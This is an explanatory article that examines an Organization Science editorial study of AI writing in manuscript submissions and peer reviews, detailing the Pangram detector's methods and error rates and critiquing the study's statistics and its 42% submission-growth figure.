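# The Organization Science Study of AI Writing in Journal Submissions and Peer Reviews

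## The journal, its review process and the study

Organization Science is an academic journal about organizations and the people who work in them. On April 27, 2026, four of its editors published *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the AI writing that had reached the journal since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They examined both sides of peer review, in which a journal asks other scholars to assess a manuscript before an editor decides whether to publish it. They had the submitted manuscripts, the reviewers' reports and the editors' decisions. To their knowledge, no journal had reported on AI writing from inside its own review process before.

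### Why scholars want to publish there

The Institute for Operations Research and the Management Sciences (INFORMS) is a professional association with about 12,500 members. It publishes Organization Science, which covers much more than operations research. The journal's *Submission Guidelines* list psychology, sociology, economics, political science and strategic management among the fields it draws on, and the journal accepts both qualitative and quantitative work.

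Organization Science (2024) put its acceptance rate at about 8%. This selectivity is part of the journal's appeal, but much of the appeal comes from journal lists, which are fixed sets of journals that schools count when deciding on promotion or pay, or that are used to rank schools. The University of Texas at Dallas keeps a list of 24 journals and ranks the top 100 business schools by how much their faculty publish in them. The Financial Times has a list of 50. Organization Science is on both, and Gartenberg and colleagues note that the UT Dallas journals are also in the top category of nearly every other list, so a paper accepted there counts under almost any list. Some schools also pay for publications directly, and the University of Oregon's *The AI Deluge Upending Academia* (2026) reports bonuses of $20,000 to $60,000 per top-tier paper in some regions.

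In *More Versus Better, Part III*, an essay for Organization Science's newsletter, the editors behind the study explain why schools judge scholars by counting papers, even though the measure looks crude. A promotion case goes from a department to a school committee, a provost and a president, each further from the specialist knowledge needed to judge the work. People at every level can use a paper count, and it used to carry some information because a paper in a top journal took years to produce. The editors worry that AI makes manuscripts easy to produce while the reward for publishing them has not changed. The study uses differences in how schools react to the UT Dallas list to test that idea.

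### From submission to decision

An author uploads a manuscript to ScholarOne, a web system for handling submissions, with an abstract of at most 250 words. The study judged the AI writing in a submission mainly from its abstract. The author also certifies that no other journal is reviewing the manuscript. Submitting to one journal therefore delays submitting to another, and Gartenberg and colleagues infer from that delay that a submission reflects the author's own belief in its quality.

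That inference seems weaker for bad manuscripts than for good ones. Reviewed manuscripts took 74 days on average to come back in 2023, according to Organization Science's *It's the Annual Report* (2024). Manuscripts that editors rejected without review came back in about 15 days in the first half of 2024, so someone submitting a paper with little chance of acceptance mostly risks a wait of about two weeks.

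A managing editor first checks a new manuscript for plagiarism and other obvious problems. It then goes to a deputy editor, a generalist within a subfield, who either rejects it or assigns it to a senior editor. The senior editor, whose expertise is usually closer to the topic, can also reject it. A rejection by either editor before peer review is called a desk rejection.

If both editors let the manuscript through, at least two reviewers read it. In 2023, more than 92% of reviewed manuscripts got three or more reviews. The reviewers, who are volunteers, write comments and recommend a decision, but the senior editor makes the decision and can overrule them. Authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. The guidelines describe no such blinding for editors, who see the author's cover letter. Gartenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that decisions partly reflect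 who the author is.

The editors almost never accept a paper in the first round. The best realistic outcome is a revise-and-resubmit, an invitation to revise the manuscript and send it back, normally within six months. In 2023 the editors desk-rejected 47% of first submissions and invited revisions for about 20% of the manuscripts that went to reviewers. They accepted one paper outright. The overall first-round rejection rate was 89%. In the second round, about 75% of manuscripts received either an acceptance or a further request for revisions. The study covers manuscripts and decisions from the first round, when most rejections happen.

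The current editorial team took over in January 2023, about a month after ChatGPT came out, with what its report on that year called a new "philosophy" about desk rejection. It abolished the reject-and-resubmit decision and, according to the Organization Science newsletter, streamlined the process so that the editor-in-chief held less decision power. A simple comparison of decisions before and after ChatGPT would therefore mix the effects of AI writing with those of the new editors. The study mostly avoids this problem by restricting its main table of outcomes to manuscripts that arrived after ChatGPT's release.

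### The editors and their data

The four authors are all editors of the journal, and together they make up its AI Task Force:

- Claudine Gartenberg, of the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania, is a senior editor.
- Sharique Hasan, of Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, is a deputy editor and chairs the task force.
- Alex Murray, of the University of Oregon, is a senior editor.
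- Lamar Pierce, of Washington University in St. Louis, is the editor-in-chief.

Murray traces the idea to a meeting of journal editors in Hong Kong, where people struggled to describe a new kind of manuscript that looked like a paper but, on a second reading, contained very little. Pierce gave a similar motive in WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals*, saying that editors at several journals had a sense of what was going on but "no one had the hard evidence". That suspicion preceded the data, which matters because Gartenberg and colleagues think it unlikely that editors recognized the rejected manuscripts as AI-written. Yet at least some editors had noticed something by the time of Organization Science's *The March-April 2026 Issue Is Live* (2026), in which Pierce joked about a senior editor's email asking about the "peculiar writing" in some submissions.

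The dataset runs from January 2021 to February 2026. It contains 6,957 first submissions by 11,887 authors, and 10,389 reviews by 2,519 reviewers, or about four per reviewer. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, scored every text from 0 (human-written) to 1 (AI-generated). The months up to November 2022 serve as a placebo period because ChatGPT had not been released yet, so the detector should find almost no AI writing in them. For each manuscript, the dataset also shows where its authors worked, how often they had submitted to the journal in the past 15 years, which editors handled it and what they decided.

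The 10,389 reviews are the 79% that reviewers entered as text. The study leaves out the other 2,800 or so, which arrived as PDF files that ScholarOne does not let anyone download in bulk. The authors estimated that getting and processing the PDFs of all manuscripts and reviews, nearly 20,000 files, would have cost another $10,000. Reviewers who entered text may have used chatbots more or less often than those who uploaded PDFs, and the article does not establish which.

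The dataset is unusual because it includes rejected manuscripts. At an acceptance rate of 8%, a study of published articles covers only about one manuscript in twelve, and only after editors have selected it and reviewers have asked for changes. Such a study can't distinguish between authors no longer using AI and editors filtering out the results. First submissions show the writing as the authors sent it. Gartenberg and colleagues compared submissions with published articles at their own journal. By February 2026 a majority of submissions had some AI writing in the abstract, while the vast majority of the abstracts that the journal had published since 2021 still scored as human. Some of that gap is due to delay rather than filtering, since a paper published today may have been submitted years ago.

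Access to editorial decisions adds a human judgment of each manuscript's content, which can be compared with the detector's score and the readability formulas. It does not show how authors used AI for tasks other than writing. If authors used AI to find the literature, write the code and run the analysis, but wrote every sentence themselves, their manuscript would appear entirely human in this dataset.

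### What kind of publication it is

*More Versus Better* is an editorial. The journal received it, recorded a revision and accepted it all on April 2, 2026, which left no time for the months of double-blind review that an ordinary manuscript goes through. Under the journal's rules, the editor-in-chief may not submit new manuscripts while in office, except for editorials on the journal's behalf.

The authors asked for comments before publication and thank eight people by name. At least three of the eight hold posts at the journal, according to Organization Science's *Editorial Board*: one is a deputy editor, one works on promotion and outreach, and one sits on the editorial review board. Nearly all the comments questioned whether the study was measuring writing quality, an objection the authors report in a note without resolving. Still, colleagues' comments differ from review by a referee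 who can hold up publication, and readers should treat the statistical choices as ones that no independent reviewer could have blocked.

Pierce wrote that the paper was produced within a month, but the article describes several months of study by the task force.

Research funds from the business schools at Duke and Pennsylvania paid for the analysis. Pangram supplied research credits and technical support, which gives it a small stake in a study that relies on a product it sells. Under the data agreement, Pangram deleted the texts after scoring them and did not train its general model on them. Duke's ethics board ruled that the project was not human subjects research, on the grounds that its purpose was to improve an institution. Lawyers for INFORMS checked the project against the publisher's privacy policy.

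The authors also disclose their own use of AI. They used Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, to help write the scripts that merged the data, computed the readability scores and sent texts to Pangram, and much of the statistical code. They say they reviewed all of this code. They used the Claude chatbot to outline the discussion section and smooth awkward phrasing, and the writing assistant Grammarly for light copyediting. In *Organization Science Editorial on AI in the Review Process*, Pierce described the four as "avid users of AI" who were passing no judgment on its use.

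A more serious limitation is that outsiders cannot rerun the analysis. INFORMS's confidentiality rules allow only highly aggregated results, so the manuscripts, reviews and individual scores stay with the journal. Readers can check the published tables against each other and against the text. They could also score the journal's published abstracts, which the authors took from OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. But the central evidence concerns manuscripts that nobody outside the journal can see, so readers must trust the editors' account of it or wait for another journal to repeat the study.

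### The findings and the statistics behind them

Submissions rose 42% after ChatGPT's release, and the authors attribute nearly all of the increase to manuscripts with AI writing. Between January 2021 and January 2026, abstracts became 1.28 standard deviations harder to read on a standard readability formula. The authors sorted manuscripts into four bands by Pangram AI score (0–15%, 15–30%, 30–70% and 70%+). After ChatGPT's release, editors desk-rejected 43.7% of manuscripts in the lowest band and 69.6% in the highest. They invited revisions of 11.9% in the lowest band and 3.2% in the highest. The increase in AI-written submissions was larger at schools whose output in journals on the UT Dallas list had grown by more than the median after the list appeared. Over 30% of recent reviews also contained some AI writing. Reviews with more of it were harder to read and focused more on theory and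 less on data, but the authors found little sign that they changed editors' decisions.

Most of these results are reported in statistical terms. A standard deviation (SD) describes how far values typically fall from their average, and it allows comparisons between measures that have different scales. If the adults in a town have an average height of 170 centimeters with an SD of 10, a person who is 183 centimeters tall is 1.3 SD above the average and taller than about nine in ten of them. The average manuscript's readability fell by about the same amount, 1.3 SD.

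A regression estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding other measured factors constant, and the regression coefficient is how much the outcome changes per unit of that factor. If the outcome is desk rejection and the factor is the Pangram score, a coefficient of 0.2 would mean that a manuscript scoring 1 is 20 percentage points more likely to be desk rejected than one scoring 0, and a manuscript scoring 0.5 is 10 points more likely. The coefficient describes an association and doesn't show that AI writing caused the rejection, because people who write weaker manuscripts may also rely more on AI.

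A result is statistically significant if chance alone could not easily have produced it. Six heads in ten tosses are little evidence that a coin is biased, since a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about three times in four. But a fair coin would give 600 or more heads in a thousand tosses less than once in a billion tries. The proportion of heads is the same, but the larger number of tosses provides much stronger evidence. The study's tables mark coefficients with one, two or three stars when the probability of getting a result at least that extreme by chance is below 10%, 5% or 1%. One star is a lenient standard, so results with only one deserve some caution.

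Fixed effects restrict a comparison to cases within the same group. Suppose one editor rejects 60% of manuscripts and another 30%, and neither cares about AI. If the stricter editor receives most of the AI-heavy manuscripts, a plain comparison will make AI writing appear to increase the chance of rejection. With editor fixed effects, the regression compares each manuscript only with others that the same editor handled, and the false gap disappears. The study uses fixed effects for editors, authors, manuscripts and reviewers in different parts of its analysis. It also uses them for calendar quarters, so a manuscript from 2021 is never compared directly with one from 2025. This largely protects the desk-rejection regressions from the effects of the change of editorial team in January 2023.

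## How the study detected AI writing

Nearly every result in the study depends on scores from Pangram, an AI-text detector made by Pangram Labs in Brooklyn. Gartenberg and colleagues scored all their texts with version 3.1 from January 2026, so a change of detector can't explain a rise in scores over the years.

### From text to score

Pangram is a classifier, a neural network trained on labeled examples to distinguish AI writing from human writing. Unlike many older detectors, it doesn't measure how predictable a text's words are, a method based on the theory that chatbots choose likelier words than people do. Pangram's developers collected human texts and had chatbots write a counterpart to each, which Emi and Spero (2024) call a synthetic mirror in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*. Because a mirror resembles the original in subject and length, the network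 has to learn differences of style. The developers then ran the network on more human writing, collected the texts it wrongly flagged as AI-written, generated mirrors of those texts and trained it again.

A false positive is a human text that the detector flags as AI, and a false negative is an AI text that it passes as human. Pangram's developers consider false positives worse because they can lead to false accusations. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026), the technical summary published with that version, reports that they weighted the training and adjusted the outputs to make a false positive one-fifth as likely as a false negative. Gartenberg and colleagues infer that their figures may understate the amount of AI writing in recent submissions.

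Earlier versions of Pangram gave nearly every text a score close to 0 or 1, which suited texts written entirely by a person or a chatbot but not human drafts that a chatbot had edited. The version 3 series uses a method that Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) described in *EditLens*. They took human texts from before the release of modern chatbots and had three AI models edit them, using 303 instructions that ranged from correcting grammar to rewriting everything. They then measured how far each edit had moved the text from the original, using cosine distance, which compares numerical representations of two texts' content. A distance of 0.03 or less counted as human (0 on the final scale) and 0.15 or more as fully AI-generated (1). A distance of 0.09, halfway between, became 0.5.

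The network then learned to estimate this number from the edited text alone, since a journal or a teacher never sees the original. To test whether the number matched human judgment, Thai and colleagues asked three people who read a lot of AI text to judge which of two edited versions contained more AI editing. Agreement among the three people and the distance measure was 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is decent for a question without a precise answer.

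The network does not output the score directly. It assigns the text a probability of belonging to each of several buckets, ordered from no AI involvement to complete AI generation, and the score is the average of the bucket midpoints, weighted by those probabilities:

score = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + pₙmₙ

Here p is the probability of a bucket and m is its midpoint. Suppose there are four buckets, with midpoints of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If the network assigns all the probability to the second bucket, which represents light editing, the score is 0.375. The score is also 0.375 if the network assigns two-thirds to the lowest bucket and one-third to the highest, even though the text is then probably human, with a substantial chance of being entirely AI-generated.

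Pangram divides long texts into windows of about 400 words and scores each one. Gartenberg and colleagues average the scores, weighted by the number of words. If a chatbot wrote one of five equal windows and a person wrote the other four, the average is about 0.2, which is roughly the share of AI text. An abstract of at most 250 words fits in a single window. Gartenberg and colleagues acknowledge that its score mixes the detector's confidence that AI was involved with its estimate of how much, so a score of 0.4 does not mean that a chatbot wrote 40% of the words.

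Even a perfectly confident detector's percentage would be ambiguous. *MixDetect* (2026), which presents a rival method, defines the overall amount of AI editing as the proportion of the text edited multiplied by the intensity of the editing, so heavy edits to a fifth of an abstract and light edits to all of it can give the same total. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) objects more generally that the percentages are outputs of a detector, and nobody has independently established that they are proportions of AI text. This objection can apply even to a highly accurate detector, because it can separate human from AI texts almost perfectly and still give intermediate scores that are hard to interpret.

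### The four bands

The study uses the continuous score in its regressions. For its graphs and tables, it uses the four bands, which the authors interpret as follows:

- **0–15%:** little or no AI writing.
- **15–30%:** "collaborative" use, with the researcher still doing most of the creative work.
- **30–70%:** the researcher has given the AI substantially more control.
- **70%+:** mainly AI-generated text.

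Gartenberg and colleagues describe these thresholds as judgment calls and report that other groupings produce similar findings. As a reference point, they also scored their own article, which got 8.8%. Pangram labeled it fully human, even though they had used AI to outline a section and improve phrasing. They attribute the score to light copyediting in the main text, but in an endnote they attribute much of it to AI-written definitions of the readability measures. The article is a poor guide to the bands because it is long enough for its score to approximate a share of the text, whereas an abstract's score does not.

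The description of the 30–70% band seems too harsh. In a technical post on version 3.0, Pangram gives the example of a human-written paragraph about the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro that scored 0.52 after someone asked ChatGPT to clean it up for submission to a literary journal. Pangram labeled the result lightly edited, but the study would place it in the 30–70% band, among texts whose authors had handed over substantial control. Thai and colleagues found that a single round of AI editing raised the score of a human text by 0.38 on average. Their instructions included heavy edits such as adding detail, so a grammar check would normally raise the score less. Still, many authors in the 30–70% band may have written their own abstract and asked a chatbot to polish it.

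When expert editors revised AI-generated texts, by contrast, the scores fell by 0.33 on average, enough to move a text from the top of the scale into the 30–70% band. The band therefore probably includes both human drafts that AI polished and AI drafts that people revised, and the score doesn't show which is which.

Other researchers use different thresholds. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) uses a public version of EditLens and treats scores below 0.16 as human and above 0.63 as AI-generated, with a single category between them. These cutoffs are close to the Organization Science study's outer thresholds but provide no evidence for a dividing line at 30%. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) avoids having to choose such cutoffs by measuring the share of windows in a book that Pangram flags, which is possible for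 books but not for abstracts.

Pangram has since changed its scale. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) sets the boundaries between human, lightly assisted, moderately assisted and AI text at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. A journal that repeated the study with a newer version would have to choose new bands, and its percentages would not be directly comparable with Organization Science's.

### How often the detector is wrong

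The study reports that Pangram is 99.84% accurate on human writing and cites the technical summary of version 3.1, which does not contain that figure. The figure comes from the announcement of version 3.0 (Pangram, 2025) and refers to human-written essays. Pangram classified 99.84% of them as fully human, 0.14% as lightly AI-assisted, 0.013% as moderately assisted and 0.0064% as fully AI-generated, so most of the misclassified essays were labeled only lightly assisted.

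For version 3.1 of Pangram, Emi and colleagues report false positives on 0.03% of 62,971 academic texts and 0.05% of 65,053 biomedical papers. The rate was much higher for poetry, at 3.5%. The company also tested version 3.0 on peer reviews written in 2022 for the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large AI conference. That version wrongly labeled about one in 1,000 reviews as lightly edited with AI and none as fully AI-generated. Pangram ran these tests on its own product, but they cover the kinds of writing a journal receives.

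The study relies on an independent test in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, by the economists Jabarian and Imas (2025). They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and had four AI models write a matching version of each. They then ran all the passages through Pangram, two commercial competitors and one free detector. Pangram flagged none of the human passages at a threshold of 0.5 or higher, and two (0.1%) at a threshold of 0.1. It missed between 0.45% and 3.8% of the AI passages, depending on the model and the threshold. It also did well on AI passages rewritten by StealthGPT, a paraphrasing tool sold for evading detectors, while one competitor, GPTZero, missed about half or more of them in most categories.

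These results are impressive, but they apply only partly to the study. Jabarian and Imas tested passages from novels, news, blogs, résumés, and reviews of products and restaurants, but no academic writing. Every passage was either fully human or fully AI-generated, so the test didn't measure accuracy on edited text. It also predates version 3.0, which changed what the score means. Gartenberg and colleagues argue that a newer version makes them more confident in its accuracy. That is reasonable for fully human or fully AI-generated text, but most of the difficulty is with text that mixes the two.

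Thai and colleagues tested whether a model could distinguish AI-edited text from human and AI-generated text. Their best model sorted texts into the three categories with 90.2% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for GPTZero, but it was worst at identifying edited texts. In a separate test with Grammarly, the command to fix mistakes produced the lowest scores and commands to summarize or add detail produced the highest, as one would hope.

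In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested Pangram 3.3.2 on 495 human passages and on text from three more recent models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pangram flagged none of the human passages and caught all 297 AI passages written from a simple prompt. Epoch AI also gave each model five passages by a particular author and asked for a new one in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations overall, 25% of the scientific ones, and 48% of the scientific ones written by Gemini. A scholar who wants a consistent style might naturally give a chatbot a few of their own papers to imitate, even with no intention of evading a detector.

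Pangram can also miss text from new models until the company updates it. When the company released version 3.3 in May 2026, it acknowledged that the detector had mislabeled some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human in the preceding weeks (Pangram, 2026). The study's data end in February, so those models probably had little effect on its results. But the same delay could have affected earlier releases, in which case the study would be most likely to undercount AI writing in the newest submissions.

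Detectors also agree less on real writing than laboratory results might suggest. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared an older version of Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had labeled AI-generated. The two detectors agreed on 88.2% of the articles. In nearly all the disagreements, Pangram had flagged an article that GPTZero labeled human-written. Nobody knows which detector was right, though GPTZero's weaker results elsewhere suggest that it missed some AI-generated articles.

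If people had written all 6,957 submissions without AI, about 11 would be flagged as having some AI involvement at the 0.16% error rate from Pangram's announcement. At the 0.0064% rate for the most serious error, most likely none would be labeled fully AI-generated. A 5% error rate would produce about 350 false flags, enough to distort a band of several hundred manuscripts. However, Pangram's published rates apply to its own labels, so they don't establish how often a human abstract scores above 15%, the study's lowest threshold.

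### What the placebo period can check

The placebo period is a direct test of that threshold, because scholars wrote those submissions for the same journal, in the same genre and under the same word limit as the later ones. Any AI writing Pangram finds there is very likely a false positive. Gartenberg and colleagues report that Pangram classified nearly all of these submissions as human, apart from some noise, and that the shares stayed flat until ChatGPT's release.

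The article's text doesn't put a number on the noise, but its published counts allow an estimate. One chart gives the AI bands of rejected manuscripts whose later fate the editors tried to trace. A separate table gives rejections after ChatGPT. If the chart covers the whole period since January 2021, the difference between the two is the number of rejected manuscripts from the placebo period:

| AI band | All rejected manuscripts | Rejected after ChatGPT | Implied placebo-period rejections |
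|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 4,180 | 2,328 | 1,852 |
| 15–30% | 702 | 612 | 90 |
| 30–70% | 639 | 629 | 10 |
| 70%+ | 412 | 412 | 0 |

The assumption looks sound because the last column adds up to 1,952, which would be 87% of the 2,242 submissions in the placebo period, a normal rejection rate for this journal. On these numbers, about 5% of human abstracts scored above 15%, 0.5% scored above 30%, and none scored above 70%.

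False positives are too rare in the two upper bands to explain any of the main results, but they are a bigger concern in the 15–30% band. If human abstracts scored above 15% as often after ChatGPT's release as before it, up to about 130 of the 771 manuscripts in that band, or one in six, could be false positives. Estimates of the share of submissions with any AI writing depend on the 15% threshold, so false positives probably make them a little too high. AI writing that the detector missed lowers the same estimates.

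Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) provide a second, much larger placebo test in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?* They ran Pangram 3.3.2 on the abstracts of about 226,000 US doctoral dissertations in science and engineering. They found AI writing in none of the abstracts from before 2023 and in 29% of those from 2026. A detector that reacted to ordinary academic prose would have flagged the older abstracts too.

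A placebo period contains almost no AI writing, so it can't show how much AI writing the detector misses. It also can't show whether a score of 0.5 represents more AI involvement than 0.3. Using it as a baseline also assumes that human writing has stayed the same. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* found the word "notably" 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times as often. If scholars have picked up these habits from reading AI prose, their own writing might now score higher than it would have in 2021. That could hardly account for hundreds of abstracts above 70%, but it could add to the number in the lower bands.

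### Writers whose first language is not English

Early AI detectors were biased against non-native English speakers. In 2023 Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test, and on average the detectors flagged more than half as AI-generated. This was probably because the detectors relied on predictability as a sign of AI writing, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and more common phrases, which makes their text more predictable.

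Pangram works differently, and Emi and colleagues report that version 3.1 flagged none of the same 91 essays. This is limited evidence, because a detector with a true error rate of 1% could easily make no errors on so few essays. Emi and colleagues also warn against relying on public test sets, since developers can train on them. Masrour and colleagues list fewer false positives on non-native English among the improvements in version 3.3, which implies that earlier versions had some.

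The study's own test is more convincing. In an online appendix, Gartenberg and colleagues compared texts from before ChatGPT by the country where the writers worked, and almost all scored low regardless of country. Country of employment is a rough proxy for first language, but a bias as large as the one Liang and colleagues found would still have been obvious. Pangram therefore probably does not simply mistake second-language English for AI writing.

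Pangram can also give translated text a high score, even though its definition of light assistance includes translation. One reviewer for the International Conference on Learning Representations wrote reviews in Chinese and had GPT translate them. Pangram rated one of the reviews as lightly AI-edited, two as moderately edited and two as heavily edited. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* notes that the documentation for a later version, Pangram 4.1, lists AI translations as outside the detector's scope. A chatbot did choose the English words in such cases, so the detector is not exactly wrong, but a high score for a translated abstract is no evidence that a chatbot did the thinking. The placebo period can't test for this problem because scholars didn't yet have chatbots to translate with.

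### Do abstracts represent whole manuscripts?

Scoring only abstracts saved money, but the results would be misleading if authors used AI mainly for the abstract or mainly for the rest of the manuscript. Gartenberg and colleagues therefore scored the full text of 230 manuscripts (a chart of the same data gives 231). They chose 104 whose abstracts scored below 30%, 49 between 30% and 70%, and 77 above 70%. The groups' abstracts averaged 12.3%, 46.7% and 95.5%. They divided each manuscript into introduction, theory, methods, results, discussion and conclusion, and scored each part separately.

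Manuscripts with high-scoring abstracts had high scores throughout, especially in the introduction, theory, discussion and conclusion. The methods and results sections scored lower but still contained meaningful amounts of AI writing. An abstract score above 70% is a good sign that AI wrote much of the manuscript, although there were exceptions.

A low-scoring abstract is much less informative about the rest of the manuscript. Gartenberg and colleagues report high levels of AI writing in the bodies of the low and medium groups too, and some manuscripts with almost none in the abstract had a great deal in the body. They conclude that abstracts are a reasonable proxy in aggregate but not for individual manuscripts. That seems right for the highest-scoring group, but it seems to overstate how reliable abstracts are in the lowest-scoring group. An author might have written the abstract personally,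 because it is short and everyone reads it, but had a chatbot write the literature review.

Some of the AI writing detected in the bodies of manuscripts could be false positives. Emi and colleagues warn that reference lists, dense equations and faulty extraction of text from PDFs can raise scores. The article also gives no baseline from full manuscripts written before ChatGPT. But equations and tables are most common in methods and results, where the scores were lowest, so such errors probably explain only a small part of the AI writing detected.

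The 0–15% band is therefore best understood as manuscripts without detectable AI writing in the abstract. Some of them contain plenty of it elsewhere, so the study undercounts manuscripts with AI writing, perhaps by a lot. The size of the undercount is unknown because the editors oversampled high-scoring manuscripts. Gross and colleagues used a random sample of complete dissertations, balanced across fields and years, for their own check, and they also concluded that abstracts could stand in for full texts.

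The mixture also affects comparisons between bands. If AI writing anywhere in a manuscript goes with weaker research, the undetected cases in the lowest band make it look worse than purely human work would, and the true gap is larger than the measured one. But AI writing in the abstract may differ from AI writing elsewhere, because someone who leaves a chatbot's wording in the most visible paragraph of a paper may also have been careless with the analysis. The score would then partly measure care. The full-text sample is too small and selective to separate these explanations.

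Scoring every manuscript in full would fix the sampling problem, but it would still miss AI used for coding, literature searches or ideas. The company acknowledges that its detector cannot determine where an idea came from. A manuscript based on three years of fieldwork could end up in the top band if a chatbot wrote its abstract.

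## The count of submissions and the 42% figure

The rise in submissions should be the study's easiest finding to establish, because counting manuscripts doesn't require an AI detector. Gartenberg and colleagues write in their abstract that volume "has risen 42% since the late 2022 release of ChatGPT", but the dates behind the figure don't fit that description.

### How the editors got 42%

The editors compared submissions from January 2022 to November 2023 with submissions from January 2024 to November 2025. Each window covers 23 months and starts in January, so seasonal swings should mostly cancel out. Twelve of the first window's 23 months came after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, although the editors describe that window as "before ChatGPT, but after peak-COVID".

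This may be a misprint, since January 2021 to November 2022 is also 23 months and ends with ChatGPT's launch, but the editors have not said that it is. The April 27 version and the later issue version print the same dates, and the online appendix doesn't discuss them. In the last of its three newsletter essays on the study, Organization Science repeated that submissions were up 42% "since the launch of ChatGPT".

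If the printed dates are correct, the figure measures growth from 2022–23 to 2024–25. The baseline then includes any extra submissions that ChatGPT brought in its first year, so 42% understates the full rise. The understatement is probably small, because Organization Science described its 2023 totals as "pretty similar to the previous few years". For the same reason, a baseline of 2021–22 would probably give a similar percentage.

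The journal's own report on 2023 shows that submissions were flat that year, which contradicts the claim by the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport, in *Easy is Overrated*, that they increased rapidly starting in 2023. First-round submissions in roughly the first half of 2024 were 22% above the same period of 2023, according to Organization Science's *A Midsummer Night's Dream Report* (2024), and Pierce (2025), in *It's the 2024 Organization Science Annual Performance Report!*, gave the same increase for the whole year. For submissions across the two-year window to be 42% above a flat baseline, the 2025 count must have been about a third higher than the 2024 count.

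A year's delay is compatible with AI as the cause. Early chatbots were much weaker, scholars had to learn to use them, and a chatbot can't do much for a paper while its author is still collecting data. But the delay also makes the launch date by itself poor evidence, because anything else that changed around the start of 2024 would fit the timing as well.

The published totals allow a rough check on the size of the rise. Of the study's 6,957 submissions, 6,737 have a Pangram score. Gartenberg and colleagues' appendix implies that 2,022 of these arrived in the 23 months before ChatGPT's launch, and their table of outcomes lists 4,715 from the 39 months after it. Scored submissions therefore rose from 88 a month to 121, an increase of 38%. The other 220 submissions have no score and no published date. The increase would be 24% if they all came before the launch and 44% if they all came after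 it. So 42% is a possible average for the whole period since the launch, but it is near the top of the range.

### Growth before ChatGPT

Submissions also rose by 20% during the COVID-19 pandemic. Gartenberg and colleagues call this "half the size of the AI effect", which assumes that AI caused the entire 42% increase. They don't give the dates for the pandemic comparison, but it does show that submissions to this journal can rise by a fifth without chatbots.

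The editors also acknowledge that submissions were rising before ChatGPT, and attribute this to schools that reward publication counts. They don't give a growth rate, but one can be estimated from the appendix. Its summary table covers 14,255 first submissions. If these go back to January 2013, as the article's charts do, the journal received about 76 a month from 2013 to 2020. From January 2021 to November 2022 it received between 88 and 97 a month, depending on when the unscored submissions arrived. The midpoints of the two periods are about five years apart, so submissions grew 3% to 5% a year.

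At that pace, submissions would have risen by 6% to 10% between the two windows that the editors compared, so the old trend could explain up to about a quarter of the 42%. Growth in 2025 alone was several times faster than the trend.

### How the mix of submissions changed

Gartenberg and colleagues report that nearly all abstracts were in the lowest band before the launch, and that the number in that band began to fall immediately afterward. The numbers in the other three bands rose steadily, and together they made up most new submissions by February 2026. Newport, summarizing the first newsletter essay, says the share with minimal AI writing was closer to 30% by the end, down from almost 100%.

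The totals since the launch look less dramatic because they average over the whole 39 months, including the early ones when few authors used chatbots. The monthly figures before the launch are estimates from the percentages in the appendix:

| AI band | Manuscripts since launch | Share | Per month before launch | Per month since launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 58% | 83 | 71 |
| 15–30% | 771 | 16% | 4 | 20 |
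| 30–70% | 717 | 15% | less than 1 | 18 |
| 70%+ | 473 | 10% | 0 | 12 |
| All scored | 4,715 | 100% | 88 | 121 |

The lowest band therefore still makes up 58% of all submissions the journal has received since ChatGPT came out. Both this figure and the 30% are correct, but they cover different periods, and only the 30% is a good guide to what an editor sees now.

According to the article's introduction, "heavily AI-generated" submissions account for nearly all of the rise. In the table, total submissions went up by 33 a month. The 70%+ band contributed 12 of those, a little over a third, and the 30–70% and 70%+ bands together contributed 30, about nine-tenths. The claim therefore holds only if "heavily AI-generated" includes the 30–70% band, which probably contains many human drafts that a chatbot polished. The abstract's wording, that the rise in "AI-generated writing" accounts for nearly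 all of the trend, is easier to defend.

### Did AI cause the rise?

Gartenberg and colleagues base their causal claim mainly on the change in the mix. They observe that the increase in the upper three bands equals the rise in the total plus the fall in the lowest band. This would be true whatever the cause, because every scored manuscript belongs to exactly one band, so the changes in the bands must add up to the change in the total.

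Suppose a journal used to receive 100 manuscripts a month, all written without AI. A few years later it receives 140, of which 80 have AI writing and 60 don't. Manuscripts with AI writing rose by 80 and the others fell by 40, so in the accounting sense AI writing explains more than the total rise of 40.

Suppose that without chatbots the journal would still have received 100 manuscripts. Then 40 of the 80 AI-written manuscripts would have come anyway, from scholars who now have a chatbot draft what they used to write themselves. The other 40 exist only because AI made them easy to produce, so AI caused the whole increase. But suppose the field had grown and the journal would have received 140 manuscripts without chatbots. Then all 80 would have come anyway, and AI caused none of the increase. The editors would see the same bands and totals in both cases. The cases differ in how many manuscripts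 would have arrived without AI, which nobody observed.

In 2023, AI writing was already spreading in submissions to Organization Science while total submissions stayed flat, which suggests that authors were mostly using chatbots on papers they would have submitted anyway. This is a reason not to assume that more AI writing meant more manuscripts, at least in the early period.

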